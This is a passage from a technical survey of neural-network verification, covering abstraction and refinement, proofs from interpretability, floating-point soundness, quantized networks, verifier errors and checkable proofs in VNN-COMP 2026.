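Two true-or-false facts are enough for a proof that covers every value of n. Microsoft's tool SLAM applied the method to Windows device drivers, which Urban and Miné count as a success. They add that refinement sometimes never ends. On the division program from the first section, a tool that refines from one failed path at a time could add "q = 0 and r = a", then "q = 1 and r = a − b", and so on forever without finding a = q·b + r.

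### What the text of a network lacks

The driver already contained the predicate "n = old" as a loop test. A programmer wrote it because old records the count at the moment of locking, which also makes it useful in the proof. The only conditions in a ReLU network are the tests z > 0, one per neuron. Adding one of them as a predicate amounts to the case splitting described earlier, and there is no way to tell from the weights which neuron to choose.

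Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, attribute the difficulty to neurons lacking the inner structure of a program state, which consists of values of given variables, so a tool can drop the irrelevant ones. The driver's property also depends on only a few variables, however long the rest of the driver is, while removing one neuron from a dense layer can change the value of every neuron in the next layer.

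### Rectangles around an activation function

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) was the first paper to propose abstracting networks for verification, according to Ashok and colleagues. It keeps all the neurons and encloses the sigmoid function in rectangles. With rectangles of width 1, for example, a pre-activation between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.50 and 0.73. Halving the width splits that range into 0.50 to 0.62 and 0.62 to 0.73.

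A solver then looks for an unsafe output. If it finds a spurious one, the tool narrows the rectangles and starts again. The counterexample shows that refinement is necessary but doesn't affect where it happens, so Pulina and Tacchella called their method "counterexample-triggered" instead of "counterexample-guided".

Pulina and Tacchella's network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples to predict the position of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. Their method proved that the network's output stays within given bounds. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, objects that a line of code after the network could cut off any output outside the bounds, and that one can calculate the arm's position without machine learning. Pulina and Tacchella also added spurious counterexamples to the training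 data, and the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

### Merging neurons by their effect on the output

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) simplifies the network instead of its activation function. It merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network satisfies y ≤ c, so does the original.

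To do this, the tool has to determine whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Many neurons do both, through different connections. The tool replaces each of these with up to four copies that keep the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing ones among them. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value moves the output in only one direction. The network still computes the same function, with up to four times as many neurons.

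Two neurons of the same kind in the same layer can then be merged. If raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection, and otherwise the smaller. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the two original weights on that connection.

In the two-neuron network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) both have an outgoing weight of 1, so they are of the same kind. However, a larger weight produces a larger sum only if the value it multiplies is not negative. Values that come out of a ReLU always meet this condition, but x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1]. Merging the neurons anyway gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0 at (1, −1), although the network outputs 2 there. The remedy is to shift the inputs. With u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, both in [0, 2], the neurons are

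h1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2)

h2 = ReLU(u1 − u2)

The larger weights are 1 and 1, the larger constant is 0, and the outgoing weights add up to 2. The merged network is therefore

y′ = 2·ReLU(u1 + u2) ≤ 8.

To prove y ≤ 2.5, the tool uses a solver to search for a violation in the merged network. The solver returns u1 = u2 = 2, where y′ = 8. These values correspond to the input x = (1, 1), where the original network outputs 2, so the violation is spurious. The tool then splits the merged neuron, which restores the original network, so the merge did not help. Interval bounds on the unmerged network had already given y ≤ 4, which is tighter than the 8 reached by the merged network. Merging helps only when neurons have similar weights or the property holds by a wide margin.

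A larger network offers a choice of neurons to split, and the counterexample does guide that choice. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons have the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and the merged neuron has (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons return 1, 4 and 2, while the merged one returns 4. For each neuron, the tool multiplies the error in each weight by the error in the neuron's output and keeps the largest product. This gives 3·3 = 9, 0 and 2·2 = 4, so the tool separates the neuron with weights (1, −2) from the others. Unlike the driver's counterexample, which led to a fact about the program, this one leads to a ranking of neurons by numerical error. But the refinement always ends, because at worst it restores the original network.

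### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues tested the method by running the solver Marabou with and without merging on the ACAS Xu networks from earlier sections. Each network has 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. The time limit was 20 hours per query, and the median times cover only the queries that both versions solved.

| Queries | Solved without merging | Solved with merging | Median time without | Median time with | Average final size |
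|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (two properties of 45 networks) | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 neurons |
| 900 (local robustness) | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104 neurons |

On robustness, merging made the median query hundreds of times faster, but that median covers only the queries that both versions solved, and merging solved 88 fewer queries overall. On the other 90 queries, merging helped even though the final networks were larger than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged. Starting with as much merging as possible, which left at most four neurons per layer, also worked better than stopping when the merged network began to violate the property on sample inputs.

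Later work has changed parts of this loop. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) keeps the merging rule and reuses what the solver derived about one abstract network when verifying the next. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) refines the property along with the network. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation called Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant bound to keep the result sound. In the two-neuron network, h2 is at most 2, so freezing it gives y ≤ h1 + 2 ≤ 4, half the bound from merging. For image classifiers, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) removes connections from the convolutions and restores them when the abstraction is too coarse.

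### Clustering neurons by behaviour

Ashok and colleagues point out that Elboher and colleagues tested their method only on networks with five inputs, and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of outputs. For networks that take images as input, they propose instead to merge neurons that behave alike. Their tool runs the network on a set of sample inputs, records each neuron's outputs, and groups neurons whose outputs are similar. It keeps one neuron from each group, with its incoming weights, and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

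Suppose the sample inputs for the two-neuron network are (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both neurons return 0.5, 1 and 0 on these inputs, so the tool merges them. If it keeps h1, the merged network computes 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which matches the original on all three samples. The original returns 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the merged network returns 4 at the first point and 0 at the second. Because this kind of merging can make the output too high or too low, a proof about the smaller network does not carry over to the original without a bound on the error.

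The smaller network can be deployed in place of the original. In experiments on digit classifiers with six hidden layers, the tool could remove 5.7% of the neurons from a network with 50 per layer, 39.9% with 300 per layer and 61.7% with 1,000 per layer, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Wide networks evidently contain many near-duplicate neurons. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the largest original network but finished in under 21 minutes on its reduced version.

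The more ambitious use is to transfer the proof back to the original network by widening each layer's bounds according to the distance between each neuron and its representative. On a network with 300 neurons per layer, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed | Proofs transferred | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
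| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

With 19.4% of the neurons removed, DeepPoly still proved robustness for 196 images on the smaller network, but the widened bounds were too loose to transfer any of the proofs.

Ashok and colleagues describe the transfer as sound, but their theorem uses distances measured only at the sample inputs, and a robustness property covers a whole box around each one. For example, a network's output could be the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 + 100·x2). If every sample has x2 = 0, the neurons agree on all of them and their distance is 0. With ReLU(x1) as the representative, the transferred bounds for a radius of 0.1 around (0.5, 0) run from 0.8 to 1.2, but the true output at (0.5, 0.1) is 11. The transfer is sound only if the distances also hold throughout the box.

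*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more recent method that avoids sampling. It uses the tool CORA, which merges neurons whose computed bounds over the whole input region are similar and replaces them with intervals. If x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], both neurons of the running example lie in [0.25, 1.25]. Replacing them with that interval removes the ReLUs and gives y between 0.5 and 2.5, which proves y ≤ 2.5 on this region. The method aims to produce a proof that an independent program can check. One part of the proof shows that the abstract network satisfies the property, and another shows that the abstract network encloses the original.

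### Activation patterns as preconditions

None of these methods asks what a neuron represents. Another line of research looks for statements about hidden neurons that could serve as the assertions a programmer would have written. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for partial activation patterns, which fix the phases of some neurons and leave the rest open. A pattern is useful if every input that fits it satisfies a chosen postcondition, such as "the network answers class 1". Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers:

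v1 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  v2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

w1 = ReLU(0.5·v1 − 0.2·v2),  w2 = ReLU(0.1·v2 − 0.5·v1)

The score for class 1 is w1 − w2, and the score for class 2 is w2 − w1. If v1 is on and v2 is off, then w1 = 0.5·v1 is positive and w2 is 0, so class 1 scores higher. The pattern "v1 on, v2 off" is therefore a precondition for class 1. The pattern "w1 on, w2 off" is also a precondition for class 1, and it covers more inputs. For example, at (1, 0), v1 and v2 are both on, but w1 is 0.3 and w2 is 0.

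A pattern that fixes a neuron and all the neurons feeding into it describes a convex but often tiny region of inputs. A pattern in a later layer covers many such regions at once, and Gopinath and colleagues hope that it captures what those inputs have in common. Such a pattern can also divide a proof in two, as an assertion does in a program. The verifier uses only the layers before the pattern to prove that every allowed input leads to it, and only the layers after the pattern to prove that it implies the postcondition.

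*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns the patterns from data. It records the neurons' values on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the postcondition from those values. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, which Marabou can then try to prove. Marabou searches only a box around the training images that fit the rule, so a proof does not cover every input that fits it.

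They report two attempts on a small digit classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons:

- A rule for the digit 5 took 15 seconds to prove. It sets thresholds for values in the ten-neuron layer, which appears to hold the scores of the ten digits, so the rule is close to a restatement of the answer.
- A rule for the digit 2 fixes the phases of neurons in the 32-neuron layer. Marabou proved in its first round that inputs fitting the rule are never scored higher as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The attempt took 20 minutes.

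When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, first to the layer values of one image and then to the image itself. At that point the proof gives the user no more information than running the network would.

Prophecy can also extract rules from much larger models, but without proving them. The researchers recorded 263,168 values per image inside CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for 497 photographs of cars and trucks. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies a photograph correctly. The rules they show made no errors on the training images. On new images, the rule for correct classifications was right 67% of the time, and the rule for errors 36%. With so many values per photograph and so few photographs, a decision tree can easily find a rule that fits the training images perfectly by chance.

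### Specifications in terms of concepts

In a version called feature-guided analysis, the postcondition is not one of the network's classes but a feature that people recognise. A rule might read "if these neurons exceed these thresholds, the image shows a wet road". Engineers could use such rules to connect hidden neurons to written requirements, such as one that a car's vision system advise a lower speed on wet roads.

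A requirement of this kind links the road to the neurons and the neurons to the advice. A verifier can prove the second link because it is a statement about numbers. The first has no formal definition, for the same reason that "cat" has none, so people can only measure how often it holds on labelled images. In the device driver, "the lock is held" needs no such measurement because the program defines it.

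### Proofs from reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing the algorithm shortens proofs. They trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention layer, no ReLUs and 8,320 parameters, and average accuracy was 99.92%. Because the task is exactly defined, the researchers could try to prove a bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

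The weights show that the model uses a simple method. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies of different lengths, measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
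|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The proof with 2^25 operations relies on attention computing a weighted average. It covers the input 20, 50, 31, 7 by checking simpler inputs with the same maximum and last number, such as 20, 50, 20, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, and the bound drops by less than five percentage points.

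Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately, which ignores how the parts vary together, just as interval arithmetic does with x + (−x). Suppose one part contributes f = 10y and another g = −10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the bound on the sum is −10, while the true minimum is 0. A proof that uses the fact that g depends mainly on y can move the average of g over z, −10y + 0.5, from g to f. The first part is then always 0.5 and the second is at least −0.5, so the bound on the sum is 0, which is exact. In the table, this step doubles the proven accuracy with about the same number of operations.

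Some proof strategies treat the attention scores as if they depended on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. Among these proofs, the bound was also tighter for models that fit this explanation better, though in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of explanations, because a wrong or vague account of a model leads to a weak bound or a long proof. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied it to one-hidden-layer networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers had produced no useful bound.

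### Several features in one neuron

These models are tiny, and their tasks have short algorithms. The main reason to doubt that the approach extends to larger networks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction across several neurons. One neuron then takes part in several unrelated features.

Two neurons can store three features in this way. Let a1, a2 and a3 be the strengths of the features, each between 0 and 1, and let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

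first neuron = a1 − 0.5·a2 − 0.5·a3

second neuron = 0.87·a2 − 0.87·a3

The second neuron rises with one feature and falls with another, so a threshold on it does not isolate either feature. Prophecy's rules combine thresholds on single neurons, so they can miss a feature that lies along a direction combining several neurons. The 2019 paper left rules about weighted sums of neurons to future work.

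Even when the directions are known, interference between features makes verification difficult. To read a1, the network can apply a ReLU to the first neuron. If at most one feature is present at a time, the result is exact, since a2 or a3 alone makes the neuron negative. If all three are at full strength, the result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though a1 is 1. The scheme works because features rarely occur together in real data. A sound proof over all values between 0 and 1 must cover the rare cases where they do, unless the precondition excludes them, and nobody knows how to write such a precondition for photographs or text.

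The Max-of-4 models provide evidence on both sides. They represent 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so the numbers must share dimensions, yet the proofs still became much shorter. But Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that covers the copying step, which has to distinguish all 64 numbers. They link this to their limited understanding of how the model copies through so few dimensions.

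The researchers also found a problem that would probably get worse in deeper networks. The matrix that determines attention has one dominant direction, about 620 times stronger than the next, and it is a product of several matrices that are each close to a simple form. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. One remedy they suggest is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, but a verifier that relied on such estimates would no longer be sound.

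## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the network that runs?

Most proofs about networks are theorems about real numbers. The computer that runs the network keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so its output usually differs slightly from the output described in the theorem. The difference matters if the property holds by only a small margin, or if somebody has chosen the weights to make the difference large.

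Three computations need to be kept apart:

- The real-valued network is the function that the weights define under exact arithmetic (real-number semantics).
- The verifier computes its bounds on a machine that also rounds.
- The deployed network is the program that runs, with a particular number format and order of operations (deployed semantics).

Rounding inside the verifier can lead it to certify a false property of the real-valued network. Even a correct theorem about the real-valued network can be false for the deployed one.

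### The order of a sum

The common 32-bit floating-point format stores a number as 24 significant binary digits and an exponent. It represents every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but near 10^8 the neighbouring values are 8 apart. The sum 10^8 + 1 therefore rounds back to 10^8, and the result of a longer sum depends on how the computer groups it:

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

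In the 64-bit format both groupings give 1, and the same problem appears only near 2^53.

A neuron in a dense layer adds hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the software. Graphics processors compute parts of a long sum at the same time and can combine them in a different order from run to run. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five implementations of convolution in the software library PyTorch. On the MNIST test images, the outputs of the first layer already differed between implementations. One of the five, the Winograd algorithm, rearranges the calculation to run faster but makes larger rounding errors.

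The text of a C program does fix how a sum is grouped. C groups a − b + c as (a − b) + c, and a standard compiler regroups the sum only if the programmer permits it. An analyser such as Astrée can therefore assume the rules of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and account for each rounding where the program performs it. Developers still have to ensure that the compiler and processor follow those rules. Older Intel processors, for example, could keep intermediate results in a longer format, so a result could depend on when the compiler moved a value to memory.

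Network files contain no comparable instructions. Most verifiers read networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, as little more than an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For other operators, it refers readers to software libraries. This is enough for a verifier that needs only the mathematical function, but nobody can tell from the file exactly what the deployed network will compute. An ONNX working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related systems.

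### Robust by less than a rounding error

Jia and Rinard used rounding to find counterexamples to the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program. They trained robust classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found pairs of images. For the first image in each pair, MIPVerify reported that the network gave every image within a given distance the same class. The second image was within that distance, but the running network put it in a different class.

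Such a search is guaranteed to have images to find because networks are continuous. If we gradually change an image that the network classifies robustly into one from another class, the smallest margin within the given distance of the image changes continuously from positive to negative, so it takes arbitrarily small positive values along the way. The real-valued network is robust at those points, but a rounding error can be larger than the margin. Jia and Rinard also changed a single pixel by at most a millionth and saw the output fluctuate irregularly. No ReLU had changed phase, so the fluctuations came from rounding.

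In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked a verifier's arithmetic. They designed a network that caused numerical errors in the optimisation solver used by a complete verifier, so the verifier missed behaviour that was present even in the real-valued network. In later tests, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly gave wrong results on their network, but DeepPoly and DeepZ, which compute bounds without such a solver, did not.

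### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier encloses the output of the real-valued network. A practically sound one encloses every output that the deployed network can produce, which may be several for the same input if the order of operations varies. The property to prove then becomes:

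for every representable x, if P(x) then Q(z) for every output z that the deployed network can produce from x.

Careful verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by outward rounding, which rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after each operation. For (10^8 − 10^8) + 1, every step is exact, so the verifier returns [1, 1]. This interval contains the true value but not the 0 that the other grouping produces. For (10^8 + 1) − 10^8, the first step gives [10^8, 10^8 + 8] and the second gives [0, 8], which contains both 0 and 1. Whether the bounds cover the deployed network therefore depends on the order in which the verifier adds.

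Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. If the deployed network may add numbers in any order, the verifier will miss possible outputs for some of the orders it could use. Zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN have the same weakness, because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a plain sum of constants. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably give the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

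To test existing verification tools, researchers added hidden behaviour to an MNIST classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and gave wrong answers in others. Its accuracy was 98.11% in the first case and 0.11% in the second. One version, run with PyTorch on a graphics processor, dropped from the higher accuracy to the lower when it processed images one at a time instead of ten at a time, with no change to the weights or the images.

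The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of them as robust.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Number format (32 or 64 bits) | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

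The four passes in the third row came from DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them. Szász and colleagues attribute these passes to luck, since the methods don't guarantee them. The hardest version didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, so the last row concerns a possible order of addition that they did not observe.

Because these networks were sabotaged, the experiment does not measure how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Its result still matters to anyone who relies on a verifier when accepting networks from outside suppliers, a situation Jia and Rinard had also considered.

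### Making room for rounding errors

Numerical analysts have a standard error bound that holds for every order of addition. Suppose a computer adds n products w_i·x_i and each operation has a relative error of at most u. Leaving aside numbers too large or too small for the format,

|computed − exact| ≤ γ·(|w1·x1| + … + |wn·xn|), where γ = n·u/(1 − n·u).

For 32-bit numbers, u is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights that average 0.05 in absolute value, the sum in brackets is at most 39.2, so the error is at most 0.0018. A verifier can widen the neuron's bounds by this amount, or carry the errors through to the output and require a margin larger than their total.

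Summing 10^8, −10^8 and 1 takes two additions, so by the same reasoning the error is at most about 2u times 200,000,001, or 24. The computed result must therefore lie between about −23 and 25. This interval contains both 0 and 1, but it is so wide that a verifier using it would probably return "unknown".

The bounds can also become too wide for ordinary networks. Worst-case errors grow from layer to layer, as interval bounds do. At the 12.5-fold growth per layer in the earlier example of interval training, two layers could turn an error of 0.0018 into one of 0.29, before counting the rounding errors those layers add. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many cancel, but a sound verifier can't rely on that.

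The formula also assumes that the software adds up the products directly. The Winograd algorithm needs a different bound, and Jia and Rinard note that nobody had studied how well sound verifiers would work with it. If the hardware reduces the precision of the factors before multiplying them, as some graphics processors do to save time, u is larger.

The alternative is to fix the execution environment, including the hardware, the library version and the number of inputs processed together, and have the verifier follow it exactly. If any of these changes, the developer has to repeat the proof. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. Bit-precise software verifiers, such as those that Manino and colleagues ran on network code written in C, already work with a fixed order of operations.

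### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tolerance changed the problem, because relaxing the constraints can make a true property false.

The two-neuron network satisfies y ≤ 2 for all inputs in [−1, 1]. Suppose one tool proves this and another returns x1 = 1.00001, x2 = 0 as a counterexample. That input is just outside the allowed region and gives y = 2.00002. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the competition could have accepted both answers.

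In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule. They now require the input to satisfy the precondition exactly, and they run the network on it in a fixed environment, version 1.26.0 of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. What happens next depends on the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its answer does not count against the others.

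The new rule rejects x1 = 1.00001 but still lets tools earn points for contradictory answers. A tool that returned the input (1, 0), where y is exactly 2, would get full points for calling a true property false, and the tool that proved the property would keep its points too.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so its verdict on a counterexample very close to the threshold may differ from the verdict under exact arithmetic. If rounding pushed the output over the threshold even though the real-valued network satisfies the property, a tool with a correct proof about real numbers would lose 150 points. Specifying the software makes the verdict reproducible, but another implementation might still give a different one, and the organisers call the rule a compromise.

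### Quantized networks

An 8-bit quantized network represents each value as a whole number times a fixed scale, and whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as the total fits in the integer that stores it. For a neuron with 784 inputs, each product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 128 × 255 = 32,640 in size, so the total stays below 25.6 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2.1 billion. Jia and Rinard mention such arithmetic as a way around floating-point problems, as do Szász and colleagues.

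The proof then has to be about the quantized network, because quantization changes the function. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) that quantizing a robust network can make it non-robust, and the reverse. Nor does robustness have to rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. A single weight is enough to see why. Let y = 0.35·x with x between 0 and 1, and let the property be y ≤ 0.36. The largest y equals the weight, which the computer rounds to the nearest available value:

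| Binary digits after the point | Rounded weight | Does y ≤ 0.36 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | No |
| 4 | 0.375 | No |
| 5 | 0.34375 | Yes |
| No rounding | 0.35 | Yes |

A developer who proves the property for two digits therefore can't assume that it holds for three.

Verifiers can describe quantized arithmetic exactly. A typical layer computes a whole-number sum z, multiplies it by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number q and clips q to a range such as 0 to 255. Apart from ties, the rounding step is equivalent to

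q − 1/2 ≤ s·z ≤ q + 1/2, with q a whole number.

Clipping, like a ReLU, splits into linear cases, so the whole problem becomes an integer linear program. Giacobbe and colleagues instead translated the network into operations on bit strings and used an SMT solver.

Modeling quantized arithmetic exactly makes the search harder. Once a tool has fixed the phases of a real-valued ReLU network, only a linear program remains, but with a quantized network it must still search over whole-number variables. For bit-vector specifications, the problem is PSPACE-hard, as described earlier. Letting these variables take fractional values gives a sound approximation that is quicker to compute but less precise.

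In a binarized network, the extreme case of quantization, every weight and activation is 1 or −1. The product of a weight and an input is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so a neuron's sum is positive exactly when more than half of its inputs match their weights. For a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1, this means at least two of these statements are true: x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 1. This condition is a logical formula, so a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, can verify a fully binarized network without rounding.

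General-purpose verifiers have more trouble with such networks. VNN-COMP 2026 included 45 robustness problems on three binarized traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any of the properties. One likely reason is that the sign function jumps at zero, and any linear relaxation there has to span the jump. But at most nine of the properties could have been proved, since the other 36 were false. The results also don't show how a specialised SAT-based tool would have done.

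### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools together gave 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 of these, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output. Nearly all of NeuralSAT's 94 and nnenum's 58 were on one set of sentence classifiers. The official count does not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Faulty counterexamples are much less dangerous because anyone can check them by running the network.

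An unsound tool can also receive few penalties. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The competition still counted 204 of them as proofs and penalised only two of the tool's answers.

The choice of problems can also hide errors. The proposers of a benchmark of small image transformers removed most problems for which an attack had found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably go unnoticed. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark offers little way to check them.

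SoundnessBench tests whether verification tools claim false proofs. It includes problems with planted counterexamples that standard gradient-based searches rarely find, so the organisers know that any claimed proof for one of these problems is false. The 2026 version had 60 problems on two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and CORA none. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the regular track. The test covers only simple architectures and the kinds of counterexample its designers thought to plant.

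Vibecheck received no penalties on any benchmark, although an AI system wrote it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. It combines many of the methods described in earlier sections, including zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came second with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years.

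This is good evidence that its answers on these benchmarks were right, but the evidence comes from testing, as it does for the tools that people wrote. A bug that only shows up on other networks would not have affected the score.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users need not trust a verifier if it produces a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can consist of a list of cases and, for each case, a set of multipliers. For y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron network, the cases are the four activation patterns from earlier, and the proof adds the constraints in the third column:

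| ReLU phases | y in this case | Constraints to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| on, off | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| off, on | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| off, off | 0 | none | y = 0 |

Every row contradicts y > 2.5. The checker only has to confirm that the four cases cover all possibilities and then multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, so every branch that a complete verifier closes has such a certificate.

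Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with little extra running time. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, extends proof production to verifiers that use branch and bound, with a common proof format and a separate checker.

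These proofs guard against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but they are still about the real-valued network. A guarantee for the deployed network also requires an error bound or a fixed environment. The proofs can become very long, because each branch of the search adds a case.

Competitions for SAT solvers, which many program verifiers rely on, already require a checkable proof when a solver reports that a formula has no solution. VNN-COMP does not yet require one from network verifiers, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal.

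## What happens when software verifiers are run on network code?

A software verifier analyses the program that actually runs, including its number format and order of operations, so it could prove properties of the deployed network instead of the real-valued one. Manino and colleagues converted networks into C code and used it to test eight verifiers from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. The tools often handled small pieces of network code, but half of them solved no complete network.

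### A function that should never decrease

The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), is a cheap substitute for the sigmoid. Over the real numbers it always increases with x, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes decreases. One of the test programs asserts that softsign(x2) ≥ softsign(x1) whenever x2 ≥ x1. A counterexample is x1 = 15 and x2 = 15.00000286, rounded here to eight decimals:

1. For x1, the result is 15/16 = 0.9375, with no rounding.
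2. For x2, the computer first adds 1. Representable numbers are twice as far apart above 16 as just below it, and the exact sum, about 16.00000286, lies halfway between two of them. The tie rule selects the upper one, about 16.00000381.
3. The denominator is now slightly too large. The quotient falls just below 0.9375, and the computer rounds it to the next number down, 0.93749994.

Between these inputs, the exact function rises by about 0.00000001, while the computed one falls by about 0.00000006. A verifier that models the code in real arithmetic would therefore prove that the function never decreases, even though the computed function does. A tool has to analyse the whole network in floating-point arithmetic to determine whether later layers amplify such an error.

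### 912 programs with known answers

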